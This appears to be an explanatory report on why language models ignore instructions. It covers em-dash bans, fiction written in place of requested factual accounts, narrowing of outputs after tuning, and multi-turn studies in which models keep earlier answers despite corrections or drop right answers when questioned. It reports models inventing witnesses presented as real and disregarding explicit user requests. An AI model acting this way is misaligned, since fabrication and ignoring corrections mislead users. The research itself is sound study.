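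Some users replied to Altman with examples of ChatGPT still using em dashes. Gizmodo's *ChatGPT Achieves a New Level of Intelligence* points out that OpenAI had ChatGPT write an apology for ruining the em dash, and that the apology contained one. These examples show that the fix sometimes failed, but not how often.

In a later test, run in February and March 2026, Freeburg asked four models for 1,000-word essays on ten everyday topics under three conditions (*The Last Fingerprint*, 2026). The first had no restrictions. The second banned markdown, the plain-text codes for headings, bullet points and bold type. The third kept that ban and added the instruction "Do not use em dashes." The table gives the number of em dashes per 1,000 words.

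| Condition | GPT-4.1 | GPT-5.4 | Claude Opus 4.6 | DeepSeek V3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No restriction | 11.51 | 0.75 | 8.46 | 8.66 |
| Markdown banned | 8.20 | 0.15 | 0.19 | 4.75 |
| Em dashes banned too | 3.86 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 1.57 |

The older OpenAI model, GPT-4.1, still used em dashes after being explicitly told not to, at a rate slightly above the average of 3.23 in a sample of published essays by people. It did worse in longer pieces, with about 65 em dashes in 9,331 words. GPT-5.4 used none under the same ban. This fits Altman's statement but doesn't confirm it, because Freeburg sent the requests through the developers' interface, not through ChatGPT with custom instructions, and did not test GPT-5.1. GPT-5.4 also used few em dashes without the ban, so the ban could reduce their number only slightly.

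Without restrictions, Claude Opus 4.6 used em dashes more than twice as often as the human writers, but when told not to use them it used none, even in essays of about 5,000 words. A strong habit therefore doesn't always override an instruction. Freeburg attributes the differences between models mainly to the later stages of training, where developers can strengthen or weaken both the habit and the tendency to follow instructions.

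### Saying what is wanted instead

People often advise telling a model what to do rather than what not to do. Rana's results partly support this, since a request that never names the forbidden word can't prime it. Rana suggests replacing "Do not say Paris" with "Use only general geographic terms", but did not test any rewording. Even if rewording removed every case of priming, failed prompts would fall from 624 to 454, or from 25 to 18 percent of the total.

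Controlled comparisons of wording give more mixed results than the advice suggests. *When Verifiable Counts Depend on Wording* (2026) compares wordings of the same instruction in tasks where the answer must meet an exact count. Compliance with one "avoid" wording was 20.5 percentage points lower than with the basic positive wording, but a second "avoid" wording did almost as well as the positive one. In a follow-up with nine models, making the positive instruction longer lowered compliance by 6.7 points, and moving the target later in the instruction lowered it by 18.2 points, nearly as much as the worst negative wording did.

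*Do Coding Agents Follow AGENTS.md?* (2026) tests whether coding agents follow the rules that programmers leave for them in a file. Agents followed prohibitions significantly less often than direct positive instructions in two of the four combinations of agent and model. Compliance was also weaker for conditional rules, which apply only in certain circumstances. Claude Opus 5 followed direct instructions 78 percent of the time and conditional ones 64 percent of the time. Adding a reason to a direct instruction did not significantly change that model's compliance.

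The em dash experiment suggests the opposite. When the instruction banned markdown without mentioning em dashes, GPT-4.1 still used 8.20 per 1,000 words. Explicitly banning em dashes cut that rate by more than half, and the rate fell in all four models. If naming the em dash primed the models at all, the effect of the ban outweighed it.

Asking for what you want is a reasonable starting point, but a positive request can still allow what you don't want. "Write in flowing paragraphs" allows em dashes, and the Johnstown user had asked for a "factual account" before the first invented scene appeared. For a factual draft, it makes sense to describe the wanted text in a short, direct sentence, such as "Write an encyclopedia entry in which every person named is a real one." If the model still invents scenes, the user can add a specific ban on invented people and dialogue. None of these experiments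 tested that combination on a genre.

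## A story in place of a factual account

Unlike fiction, non-fiction is presented as true, whether or not it is accurate. A history with a wrong date is therefore non-fiction with an error in it, and a novel is still fiction even if every date in it is right.

*Generative AI & Fictionality* (Roland and So, 2026) describes several ways scholars have tried to distinguish fiction from factual writing. Ann Banfield looked for grammatical signs. Catherine Gallagher pointed to characters' names, which seem to refer to particular people but don't. James Phelan held that readers of fiction stay aware that somebody invented the characters for a purpose. A printed novel's cover usually identifies it as fiction, but a chat reply has no cover, so the user has to judge it by its wording and the request before it. Most people who ask for a factual account will take the reply as a claim about the world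 unless something in it suggests otherwise.

Suppose the Johnstown user receives one of these three answers:

| Answer | What it presents as true | What is wrong | How the user could find out |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short story about Edwin Marsh | Nothing | It is the wrong kind of text | By reading it |
| A vivid "true" account in which Marsh tells a newspaper what he saw | Everything, including Marsh | The witness is invented | By looking for Marsh in the records |
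| A dry report that dates the flood to May 13, 1889 | Everything, including the date | The flood was on May 31 | By checking the date |

Only the short story is visibly different from what the user asked for. The account with the invented witness is a fabrication, meaning that it presents an invented person, event, quotation or source as real. The report with the wrong date contains an ordinary error.

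The second reply in the original Johnstown exchange was labelled factual in its heading, but it described Marsh's thoughts on the roof, which would make most readers suspicious. If the model had left out the thoughts and given Marsh an age and a quotation, the invention would have been much harder to spot. A user who insists on non-fiction may therefore get a draft that looks more like non-fiction but is harder to check.

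### Asking for a "true" story

In early 2023, Bill Benzon was studying how ChatGPT constructs stories. He repeatedly gave it four prompts, which asked for a story, a story about a hero, a realistic story and a true story. By the time he described the results in the comments on Language Log's *This is the 4th time I've gotten Jack and his beanstalk*, he had collected more than 300 stories from these and other prompts.

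The plain request and the request for a hero almost always produced a fairy tale. With the plain request, it was often about a boy or a farmer named Jack, a beanstalk and a giant. Asking for a "realistic" story always produced physically possible events, and asking for a "true" story always produced a true one, as far as Benzon checked. For a while, ChatGPT often told stories about Sully Sullenberger, the pilot who landed a passenger plane in the Hudson River, and the education activist Malala Yousafzai.

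A single adjective in the prompt changed the output from a fairy tale to a biography, which is early evidence that a genre word usually works. A mood word worked too. When Benzon asked for a sad story he got one, though none of the stories from the first two prompts was sad.

However, Benzon checked only lightly whether the stories were true. If he recognised the protagonist, he looked no further, and otherwise he looked up the name without reading much of what he found. This would probably expose an invented protagonist, but it would miss an invented witness or a false date. Benzon thought that pressing for more detail might make ChatGPT fabricate, but he hadn't tried it. His prompt also let ChatGPT choose the subject, and it chose people who have been written about extensively. When a user asks about a particular flood, the model may have much less to draw on.

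Benzon gave no count for each prompt either. Suppose 50 of the stories were "true" ones and all 50 were about real people. A model that failed 6 percent of the time would still have about a one in 20 chance of no failures in 50 attempts, so even a perfect record would not rule out a failure rate that high.

### Asking for a poem that doesn't rhyme

Early chat models were much worse at leaving rhyme out of a poem. Walt Whitman wrote without rhyme or regular four-line stanzas. In *Bits of Grass*, Sawicki, Grześ and colleagues (2023) asked GPT-3.5, ChatGPT and GPT-4 for poems in his style, and most of the results rhymed and used regular four-line stanzas. When the researchers pointed this out to ChatGPT and GPT-4 and asked for a different structure, the models mostly kept producing the same form. Even with 17 of Whitman's poems in the prompt, only about a quarter of GPT-4's poems broke the pattern.

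GPT-4 had clearly memorized some of Whitman's poems. When Sawicki and colleagues asked it for the text of ten, it reproduced five almost word for word.

An informal trial from around the start of 2024 suggested that tuning was responsible. One user gave the same opening, which announced a non-rhyming, free-verse poem about pizza, to ChatGPT running GPT-4 and to davinci-002, a weaker OpenAI model without instruction tuning. ChatGPT's poem rhymed. The davinci-002 poem didn't, though it was bad and soon wandered off into what looked like a note about a company's staff. The trial compared only one poem from each model, and the models differ in many ways besides tuning. A model that loses track of its subject might also avoid rhyme by accident. The same user estimated that during 2024 ChatGPT went from never getting such requests right to succeeding nearly half the time.

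*Does ChatGPT Have a Poetic Style?* (Walsh, Preus and Gronski, 2024) collected 5,760 poems from GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 in 24 forms and styles. About 63 percent of GPT-4's poems contained at least one four-line stanza, compared with 18 percent in a sample of poems by people. Part of the gap comes from the choice of poems. The study asked the models for the same number of poems in every form, including ballads and quatrains, while the human sample had 475 prose poems and only 89 poems labelled as quatrains.

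Naming a form often worked. All but a few of GPT-4's sonnets had exactly 14 lines. But one request for a limerick produced five rhymed four-line stanzas, which Walsh and colleagues call the model's default. Unlike "unrhymed", which is a negative instruction, "sonnet" gives the model a pattern to follow.

Not every model has this default. *Creating a digital poet* (2026) describes how a language model was coached for seven months, using only prompts, to write poetry in Hebrew. The model learned to write coherent free verse, but attempts to teach it consistent rhyme and metre failed.

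### Tuning towards a favoured answer

The usual explanation for such defaults is that training after the first stage steers a model towards a narrow range of favoured answers. This training often begins with supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns from examples of good answers. In preference tuning, which may follow, people or other models compare answers, and training makes the preferred kind more likely.

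Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, trace the narrowing to the people doing the rating. They argue that raters prefer familiar text, a tendency they call typicality bias, and they write the rating r of an answer y to a request x as:

r(x, y) = r_true(x, y) + α log π_ref(y | x) + ε(x)

Here r_true is how useful the answer really is, π_ref is the probability that the base model (the model before this later training) gives the answer, and ε is noise. If α is above zero, raters reward an answer for being predictable.

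To estimate α, Zhang and colleagues took 6,874 pairs of answers from HelpSteer, a public set of human ratings. The two answers in each pair responded to the same request and had the same correctness rating. The estimate was 0.57 with one base model and 0.65 with another, each with a margin of 0.07. So among answers rated equally correct, the more predictable one tended to be rated more helpful. But it may also have been clearer, which matching on correctness doesn't rule out.

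Standard preference tuning would then lead to a model with these probabilities:

π*(y | x) ∝ π_ref(y | x)^γ · exp(r_true(x, y) / β), where γ = 1 + α / β

The constant β sets how strongly training keeps the model close to the base model. When two kinds of answer are equally useful, only the first factor matters. If the base model gives one kind 60 percent of the time and the other 40 percent, the favoured kind's share rises to 77 percent with γ = 3 and 92 percent with γ = 6.

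This explains Benzon's beanstalks well. Zhang and colleagues give a similar example. Their three stories beginning "Without a goodbye" all open with a woman named Elara vanishing and her side of the bed cold. According to *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* (2026), Elara is a characteristic name in stories by Google's Gemma models, while other models favour Elias.

It is a poorer explanation for a story given in place of a factual account, because someone who asks for facts doesn't find the two equally useful. Let d be the amount by which raters value the account above the story. Under the formula, the story becomes the more likely answer only if

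(α + β) · ln(π_ref(story) / π_ref(account)) > d

The logarithm is positive only if the base model assigns the story a higher probability than the account, given the request. If the words "factual account" make the account more likely than the story, typicality bias strengthens the effect of the user's instruction.

The unrhymed poem raises the same difficulty. The davinci-002 result suggests that a base model could continue that opening without rhyme. If GPT-4's base model also tended not to rhyme there, sharpening its preferences would have produced less rhyme. Raters may have liked rhymed poems whatever the request, or the model may have learned to rhyme from ordinary requests for poems and done the same here. Either would count as tuning towards a favoured answer, but typicality bias alone doesn't imply either one.

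The timing of the narrowing also suggests that ratings are only part of the cause. Zhang and colleagues measured the diversity of the poems at each stage of training for Tulu 3, a family of models with public weights. The diversity score fell from 45.4 percent in the base model to 20.8 percent after supervised fine-tuning, and then to 10.8 percent after preference tuning. About 70 percent of the fall came before preference tuning.

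Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026), in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, found that when a model loses variety depends on its training data. They compared versions of Olmo 3, an open model with 7 billion parameters, on 15 kinds of task. The Think version, trained on the worked reasoning of two other models, lost 62 percent of the base model's variety of meaning during supervised fine-tuning and another 4 percent during preference tuning. The Instruct version, trained on examples from more sources, lost 38 percent and 23 percent in those stages. The comparison isn't entirely clean, because Instruct started from the Think version, which had already lost variety. *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* cites a study by Liu in which supervised fine-tuning preserved variety and preference tuning reduced it, so the stage responsible differs between models.

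Fine-tuning may not always narrow a model's output. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) describes small models trained on an artificial language whose true variety was known. Most of the models' output varied too little, but the output of those trained on the smallest samples varied too much.

For creative writing, Karouzos and colleagues generated 16 stories from each prompt with a base model and two tuned versions of it. By their measure, the base model's 16 stories amounted to 6.9 different ones, while each tuned version's amounted to about 2.6. A separate language model, acting as judge, still preferred the tuned versions' stories to the base model's more than 97 percent of the time. A developer that trains for quality could easily accept the loss of variety.

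In 2024, *Detecting Mode Collapse in Language Models via Narration* asked whether the narrowing seen in stories also affected non-fiction. Karouzos and colleagues found it in summaries and mathematics too. On school mathematics problems, 16 answers amounted to about 1.3 different ones. Narrowing can therefore make any kind of answer more uniform, but these studies give no evidence that it makes models more likely to answer factual requests with fiction. They measured how much answers varied, not how often a model ignored a genre word.

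A related failure occurs when users ask for a random choice. A tuned model may correctly state how often each answer should appear, then give the same answer nearly every time. *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (2026) traces this failure to the training that teaches models to follow instructions. A model can therefore describe accurately what the user wants and still fail to produce it.

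### Whether false answers read more like stories

When a model gives a false answer, it may be making up a story to fill gaps in its knowledge. In *Confabulation*, Sui, Duede and colleagues (2024) looked for signs of this in three dialogue datasets that other researchers had built to study hallucinations, the usual term for a model's false or unsupported statements.

The researchers trained a text classifier on Reddit posts that experts had sorted into stories and non-stories. Each response's narrativity score was the classifier's estimate, from 0 to 1, of the probability that the response was a story. In all three collections, hallucinated responses had a higher average score than true ones.

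| Collection | Who wrote the hallucinated responses | Average, hallucinated | Average, true | Chance that the hallucinated response scores higher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FaithDial | People | 0.620 | 0.518 | 65% |
| BEGIN | People and early models such as GPT-2 | 0.658 | 0.561 | 64% |
| HaluEval | ChatGPT | 0.655 | 0.638 | 53% |

The last column is the chance that a randomly chosen hallucinated response would score higher than a randomly chosen true one, calculated from the averages and standard deviations on the assumption that scores follow a bell curve. If there were no difference, it would be 50 percent. The figure is close to that in HaluEval, the only collection whose hallucinations came entirely from a chat model. In FaithDial, which has the widest gap, people wrote the hallucinated responses.

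Sui and colleagues also fitted a curve to predict the hallucination label from the score for how much a text reads like a story. As that score rises from 0.4 to 0.8, the predicted probability of the label rises only from 65 to 71 percent, so someone checking a draft for hallucinations would learn very little from how story-like it is.

Even a larger correlation would not show that a story mode causes errors. Errors could instead make a text more like a story, as when a report includes an invented clerk. Length or subject could also affect both, since a long answer about someone's life has more room for events and mistakes than a one-line answer about a chemical symbol. FaithDial also counts a response as truthful when it stays close to a supplied source, so "I went there every summer as a child" could be unsupported, sound like a story and still be true.

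Researchers could test whether requesting a narrative causes more factual errors by asking a model the same questions twice, once for a narrative and once for a plain list, and comparing the errors per factual claim. Sui and colleagues didn't do this. They argued that hallucinations can have value because people use stories to make sense of things, and they left tests with human readers for future work. This report has no later replication with current chat models to cite.

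### What novels add to a language model

Language models learn partly from fiction. Roland and So cite Alex Reisner's count in The Atlantic, which put fiction at about a third of the roughly 170,000 books used to train Meta's LLaMA model. To see what difference novels make, they trained two versions of BERT, Google's 2018 model, one on 2 billion words of Wikipedia and the other on 2 billion words of which a quarter came from novels.

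BERT learns by predicting words hidden in a text. On Wikipedia articles that neither version had seen, the Wikipedia version predicted 65 percent of the words correctly and the mixed version 63 percent. On unseen novels, the Wikipedia version got 54 percent and the mixed version 66 percent. Even on Wikipedia, the mixed version was better at predicting certain words, including "you", "she", "him", "know", "want" and "could". Roland and So conclude that novels mainly teach a model to keep track of people and of what they think, want and say.

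They also had each version generate 50 sentences. The Wikipedia version wrote like an encyclopedia or a database of popular culture. About half of the mixed version's sentences contained dialogue, and another quarter described what characters did or thought. So about three-quarters read like fiction, although novels made up only a quarter of the training text. The sample is small, and the method of generating sentences from BERT has biases.

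A model can write something false without having learned from novels. In one sentence from the Wikipedia version, elections to the Lok Sabha, the lower house of India's parliament, take place in British India in October and November 1902, but the Lok Sabha first met in 1952. The sentence has no characters or dialogue and resembles the dry Johnstown report with the wrong date.

The experiment does little to explain why a chat model might answer a factual request with a scene, because BERT fills in blanks, and these versions had no instruction tuning and received no requests. It shows only that novels contain what a model needs to write about someone like Edwin Marsh.

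### Invented material presented as real

Models can also treat an invented subject as real. In *Shared Imagination*, Zhou, Xiong and colleagues (2024) asked 13 models to write multiple-choice questions about made-up concepts in subjects from physics to religion, and to treat each concept as established. Other models, or the same model in a new session, then tried to answer the questions. On those they answered, they chose the "correct" option 54 percent of the time, compared with the 25 percent expected from guessing.

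In a second version, the question-writing model first wrote a textbook paragraph about its concept, then based the question on that paragraph. Agreement rose to 86 percent, although the answering models never saw the paragraph. They also answered more of the questions. Claude 3 Opus, the most cautious model on these questions, answered 44 percent of the original questions and 87 percent of those based on a paragraph. Agreement between models is therefore weak evidence that the thing they describe exists.

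The models identified the concept as fictional much more often when Zhou and colleagues showed them the paragraph and asked whether the concept was real than when a question about it included an option saying it didn't exist. So a user who doubts that Edwin Marsh existed might do better to ask whether he was a real person than to ask what he did next. The answer would still need checking against a source, since these were older models and the test covered invented concepts, not invented witnesses.

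This report has no measurement of how often current chat models write fiction when asked for non-fiction. Measuring it would require a fixed set of factual requests, several answers to each, and separate counts of openly fictional stories and of invented details in answers presented as fact. Anyone could count the openly fictional stories by reading the answers. Counting the invented details would require looking up every person, quotation and event in every answer. Even that might not settle whether a detail was invented, since a real telegraph clerk in 1889 might have left no record.

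## Corrections that do not change the next answer

When the Johnstown user wrote "Stop. Non-fiction only", the model replied with a second invented scene. One likely cause is that the first scene was still in the context when the model wrote again. If so, models should do worse in conversations that contain their own earlier mistakes, and better when someone removes those mistakes. Researchers have looked for both effects, mostly on tasks whose answers a computer can check, such as arithmetic and database queries.

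### The same request in one message or in several

In *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, Laban, Hayashi and colleagues (2025) gave models the same information either all at once or a little at a time. One problem asks how long Jay needs to make 60 snowballs if he can build 20 an hour but 2 melt every 15 minutes. They split it into five messages. The first asks only how long before Jay is ready for a snowball fight, and the others supply the remaining details, including the rate, the target and the melting. The best available answer is three hours until the message about melting raises it to five, so a model that has already answered three has to revise its answer.

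A small model, GPT-4o-mini, played the user. On each turn it revealed at most one piece, whichever best fitted the conversation. The conversation ended when the tested model answered correctly or the pieces ran out, so it could make several attempts. The researchers ran 600 problems ten times each on 15 models, in more than 200,000 simulated conversations. The problems covered six kinds of task: writing code, querying databases, calling software functions, school mathematics, captioning tables and summarising documents.

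Every model did worse on every task when the information came in pieces over several messages. Performance fell by 39 percent on average, so a model that scored 90 with the full instruction would score about 55. Models kept 95.1 percent of their original performance when they received the same pieces as a bulleted list in one message. Most of the loss therefore came from spreading the problem over a conversation rather than from splitting and rewording it.

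Laban and colleagues divided the loss into two parts. They defined a model's aptitude on a problem as its 90th-percentile score over the ten runs, and its unreliability as the gap between its 90th- and 10th-percentile scores. Aptitude fell by 16 percent, while unreliability rose by 112 percent. When the information came in pieces, the best and worst runs of the same problem were about 50 points apart on average.

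Suppose a model solves a problem in all ten runs when it gets the full instruction at once, but in only six when it gets the instruction in pieces. Its average falls from 100 to 60 and its unreliability rises from 0 to 100, but its aptitude is still 100. Aptitude is a coarse measure for tasks with only right and wrong answers, because a model that succeeded in two runs out of ten would also score 100. The small loss of aptitude means that models could still solve most of the problems some of the time, but a user who asks once may not get a correct answer.

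Making the output less random helped much less in conversation. With the full instruction, lowering the temperature from 1 to 0 cut GPT-4o's unreliability from 17.8 points to 2.8. When the information came in pieces, unreliability was still about 30 points, even with both GPT-4o and the simulated user at temperature 0. Models can still vary their replies at that setting, and a small difference in an early reply can probably change the rest of the conversation.

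The researchers also tried repeating the pieces, using two models and four of the tasks.

| How the model received the information | GPT-4o-mini | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| Full instruction | 86.8 | 93.0 |
| Pieces joined in one message | 84.4 | 90.9 |
| One piece at a time | 50.4 | 59.1 |
| One at a time, repeating all earlier pieces each turn | 61.8 | 65.3 |
| One at a time, then all of them in a final message | 66.5 | 76.6 |

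Repetition recovered only part of the loss. GPT-4o scored 90.9 when given the joined message alone, but 76.6 when a final message with the same information followed a conversation. Something in the conversation lowered the score, though this comparison doesn't show whether it was the model's replies or the user's scattered messages.

Laban and colleagues suggest several reasons. Models answer too early and fill the gaps with assumptions, then rely on those answers later. They also give too little weight to the middle of the conversation, and their long replies add further assumptions. The two reasoning models in the test, o3 and DeepSeek-R1, did no better than the others, and their replies were 33 percent longer on average.

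However, the simulated user only supplied the next detail and never told the model that an answer was wrong, so the experiment shows how models handle new information, not complaints.

### When the user changes the request

In *LLMs Get Lost in Evolving User Intent*, Tack, Laban and Neville (2026) tested newer models with simulated users who changed their minds. They made a problem with a known answer the last turn of each conversation, then invented earlier turns that led up to it. The user could add a detail, revise one or switch to a related task. For example, someone looking for a restaurant in New York might mention being vegan, change the location to Brooklyn, or ask to book a table. Because each conversation ended with the original problem, the researchers could check the final answer automatically.

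GPT 5.5's accuracy on school mathematics fell from 99.0 to 80.5 percent with two changes of each type. The other eight models lost between 16 and 23 percent of their original scores on the same problems. The table shows GPT 5.5's results for each type of change.

| Changes during the conversation | Mathematics | Database queries | Search |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 99.0 | 80.0 | 65.0 |
| Two added details | 96.0 | 76.0 | 46.0 |
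| Two revised details | 97.0 | 77.0 | 61.0 |
| Two switches of task | 87.5 | 65.0 | 62.0 |
| All six | 80.5 | 71.0 | 57.0 |

Revisions are the closest of these to a correction, and by themselves they lowered scores only a little. After two revisions, GPT 5.5 scored two points lower in mathematics and three points lower in database queries. These drops could be chance, since there were only 200 mathematics problems and 100 database problems. A recent model told "Brooklyn, not New York" will usually search in Brooklyn. Switching tasks lowered scores much more in mathematics and databases, while added details were the main difficulty in search.

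Part of the trouble was working out what the user currently wanted. Tack and colleagues asked GPT 5.1 to describe the user's request at the end of each turn of the mathematics conversations. A separate model judged these descriptions correct 96 percent of the time in conversations with two revisions, but only 82 percent of the time in those with two switches.

The researchers then restated the user's whole current request at every turn, so the model no longer had to work it out. After two task switches, this raised GPT 5.5's accuracy on database queries from 65 to 75 percent, compared with 80 percent in a single turn. The older conversation may explain the remaining five-point gap, although that is a difference of only five problems.

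GPT 5.1, Grok 4.20 and Mistral Large 3 all scored zero on software engineering tasks when the request kept changing. Several agents, including GPT 5.1, used up the 100 tool calls they were allowed per turn, mostly because they kept searching the code instead of editing or testing it. That is a serious failure, but it doesn't show that they misunderstood the user.

The Johnstown user never changed the request, so a model that followed the most recent wording would have had no difficulty. This case is about how much a model's own reply can outweigh what the user wrote.

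### Old answers that survive a correction

*Breaking Contextual Inertia* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) argues that a model's earlier reasoning can outweigh a user's correction, a tendency it calls "contextual inertia". In its example, a traveller in a hurry gets a plan that involves ride-hailing and then changes the budget. The model keeps the plan and suggests spending time looking for a carpool, which defeats the purpose of saving time.

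They tested corrections directly with mathematics problems. The first message contained a complete problem with some wrong values, which the user then corrected one at a time. In the comparison conversations, the user revealed the correct information in pieces. All four of the small open models they tested did better with corrections. Qwen3-4B solved 81.4 percent of the corrected problems and 77.2 percent of the problems revealed in pieces, while Llama-3.2-3B solved 58.5 and 47.0 percent. A first message with wrong values still shows what kind of problem it is, which may be why it does less harm than one with most of the problem missing.

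To test for inertia, Chen and colleagues asked GPT-4o to rate how closely each final answer, including its reasoning steps, resembled the reply before it. The resemblance was usually strong, and about equally so whether the conversation ended with a right or a wrong answer. They concluded that models carry their earlier reasoning forward whether or not it is good.

GPT-4o also classified the cause of each failure. It attributed 70 to 90 percent of them to earlier replies that were wrong or misleading, and the rest to new mistakes in the last turn. The study included only problems that the model solved more than 70 percent of the time when it had all the information at once, so difficulty alone does not explain most of these failures.

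A repeated mistake is weaker evidence than it looks that one answer influenced the next. If a model ignores the melting snow in two successive answers, GPT-4o can detect the repetition but not whether the first answer caused it. The model might have overlooked the melting anyway. To find out, one can change the first answer and check whether the second changes too.

### Replacing earlier replies with "Acknowledged"

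*What if LLMs Ate Their Words* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) did that with 627 of Laban's problems and five models: GPT-5.6 Luna, Grok 4.5, GPT-4o, DeepSeek V3.2 and Qwen3-14B. Giving the information in pieces lowered the average score by 0.137 (Luna) to 0.224 (Qwen) on a scale from 0 to 1.

In the finished conversations, the researchers then replaced every reply except the last with the single word "Acknowledged". They left the user's messages unchanged and had the same model write the final answer again. Across 2,973 conversations, the average score rose from 0.550 to 0.577. The gain of 0.027 is small but unlikely to be zero (95 percent confidence interval 0.013 to 0.041).

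Replacing a long reply with one word also shortens the context, which might help by itself. To test this, the researchers repeated "Acknowledged" until each replacement had as many words as the original reply. In a subset of 264 conversations, the short replacements raised scores by 0.069 and the length-matched ones by 0.068, so almost all of the gain came from removing the old replies' content rather than from shortening the context. Both gains are larger than 0.027 because the subset contains different conversations, so they aren't a better estimate of the overall effect.

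The five models lost an average of about 0.186 when the information came in pieces. Removing earlier replies recovered only 0.027, about a seventh of that loss. If those replies were the whole cause, removing them should have recovered most of it.

The average gain of 0.027 combines large effects in both directions. On tasks with right and wrong answers, the replacement turned 303 of 595 failures into successes and 195 of 1,329 successes into failures. Earlier replies often contain useful work, such as a function that needs only a small change. Removing them lowered scores by 0.133 on coding tasks but raised them by 0.223 on tasks that involved calling software functions. DeepSeek's average fell by 0.149. The average gain equals the harm done by bad replies minus the value of good ones, so the harm may be considerably larger than 0.027.

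To find the harmful replies, Li and colleagues selected 237 conversations in which a model had done clearly worse than it did with the full instruction. They replaced one reply at a time and had the model rewrite everything after it. In 63.7 percent of these conversations, at least one replacement improved the final score.

That percentage should be interpreted with care because each conversation had about six replies, and so about six chances to improve. If each rerun had a 16 percent chance of doing better through random variation alone, the chance of at least one improvement in six would be 1 − 0.84⁶, or about 65 percent. The researchers had also picked conversations that went badly, and on a right-or-wrong task a failure can't get worse. The outputs did vary somewhat between runs. For 60 of the conversations, the researchers reran the replacement with the largest effect, and 43 gave the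 same kind of result all three times.

Random variation would have to be large to explain everything, though. On average, 31.5 percent of the replacements in a conversation improved the score, about twice the rate in that example, while 57.6 percent made no difference and 10.8 percent made it worse. A reply's distance from the final message had almost no relation to the effect of replacing it, so a user couldn't find the harmful replies by deleting the most recent one.

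Another reason not to use these results to predict real conversations is that the user's messages stayed the same even though the replies they followed had been removed. A person who received "Acknowledged" four times in a row would write something quite different.

Replacing the first Johnstown scene with "Acknowledged" would leave two messages in the context, both requests for facts. That should make a factual account more likely, and the same reasoning supports starting a new conversation. However, none of these experiments tested whether models keep to a genre.

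### Whether the request was clear enough

*Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation* (Liu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) argues that the main problem is the gap between what users say and what they mean. People leave things out, and a model trained to be helpful guesses what a typical user would want. The simulated users in Laban's experiment don't object to a bad guess, so if a model assumes that no snowballs melt and the next message only mentions Jay's sister, the model may treat its assumption as accepted.

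They divide the task into working out the intention and carrying it out:

P(R | C) = Σ P(R | I) · P(I | C)

Here C is the conversation, R is a reply, and the sum runs over every intention I the user might have. Suppose a model understands the user in only 60 percent of conversations and gives the right reply in 95 percent of those. If a misunderstanding always leads to a wrong reply, the model will be right 57 percent of the time. Liu and colleagues argue that larger models get better at carrying out the task but can't recover information the user never gave.

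One proposed remedy is a second model, called a mediator, which rewrites the conversation as one complete request for the answering model. The mediator follows rules that another model derived from a few pairs, each containing a failed conversation and the full instructions that succeeded. The mediator raised GPT-5.2's average over four tasks from 48.5 to 72.6, compared with about 91 for the original full instructions. Forgetting didn't seem to be the main difficulty, because a memory tool that retrieved earlier facts raised GPT-4o-mini's average only from 53.6 to 56.5, while the mediator raised it to 73.9.

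A vague opening can explain why a model guesses wrongly, but not why it keeps the guess after the user has supplied the missing fact. By the end of Laban's conversations, the user had given the full problem in pieces, and models did nearly as well with those pieces joined together as with the original wording. The mediator also had to find the user's meaning in the same conversation.

The mediator also removes the old replies from the answering model's context, because that model sees only the rewritten request. Under one of the rules the system produced, the mediator must take information only from the user and ignore the AI's responses. The improvement could therefore come from a clearer request, the removal of bad replies, or both.

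These explanations are more compatible than their titles suggest. An incomplete request encourages the model to guess, and the guess then stays in the context and influences later answers. Vagueness doesn't explain the Johnstown scenes, though, because the user had asked for a factual account from the start.

### Training models to wait and update

If a model can solve a problem given in one message but not when it is spread over five, it already has the ability it needs. In *Found in Conversation*, Chen, Wu and Leskovec (2026) used this idea to train five open models with 3 to 14 billion parameters. They first trained each model on conversations in which the assistant waited or asked for missing details until it had enough information to answer.

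In the next stage, the original model acted as a teacher for the version in training. The teacher received the whole problem in one message, while the student received it in pieces and had its own earlier replies in the context. Training then adjusted the student to reduce this loss:

L = (1 / |Y|) Σ D(pₜ, qₜ)

Y is the set of token positions in the final answer. At position t, pₜ is the teacher's probability distribution for the next token and qₜ is the student's. D is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which measures how different two distributions are and is zero when they are identical. The student therefore learned to answer as though it had received the whole problem all at once, regardless of what it had written earlier in the conversation.

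Training raised Llama-3.1-8B's score on mathematics problems given in pieces from 44.7 to 71.7 percent. The untrained model had scored 71.5 percent when it received the joined pieces in one message, so training closed the gap completely. Across the five models, training closed between 75 and 100 percent of this gap. Learning to wait raised Llama's score only to 55.6 percent, and the rest of the improvement came from the second stage. Four methods that need no training, such as instructing the model not to answer until it had every piece, made little difference and sometimes lowered the score.

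The simulated users in the main tests never corrected anything. In a preliminary test, the user gave Llama-3.1-8B some false values and corrected them later, and the trained model did about as well as it had with an ordinary user.

*Breaking Contextual Inertia* describes a training method that rewards a model for a correct final answer, and adds a smaller reward if the untrained model would have assigned that answer a high probability after seeing the full problem in one message. The method raised Qwen3-4B's score on mathematics problems with corrections from 81.4 to 89.8 percent. Rewarding correct answers alone raised it to 88.2 percent, so most of the gain on these problems came from that reward.

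Language models therefore do not inevitably ignore new information. But these were small models, and the training relied mainly on problems with known answers. To train a model to switch from fiction to fact, a developer would need a way to score whether it had done so, and checking for the heading "A factual account" would not be enough.

### Right answers abandoned when the user questions them

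A model can also change its answer too easily. In *Talking to a Know-It-All GPT or a Second-Guesser Claude?*, Lachenmaier, Bultmann and Zarrieß (2026) gave five models 2,511 solvable mathematics problems and 2,600 that lacked the information needed to solve them. They then tried three follow-ups to each reply, each in a separate conversation: "Are you sure?", the same question with the model's answer quoted, and "Shouldn't it be 36?" They suggested 36 for every problem.

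The table covers the problems that had an answer. The ranges show how the results varied between the three follow-ups.

| Model | Right answers kept (%) | Wrong answers corrected (%) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 99.2–99.5 | about 5–10 |
| Phi-4 | 97.0–99.7 | about 5–10 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 98.0–98.3 | 11.8–23.5 |
| DeepSeek-R1 (70B distilled version) | 56.6–69.1 | 62–70 |
| Mistral-7B | 63.1–92.2 | up to 62.1 |

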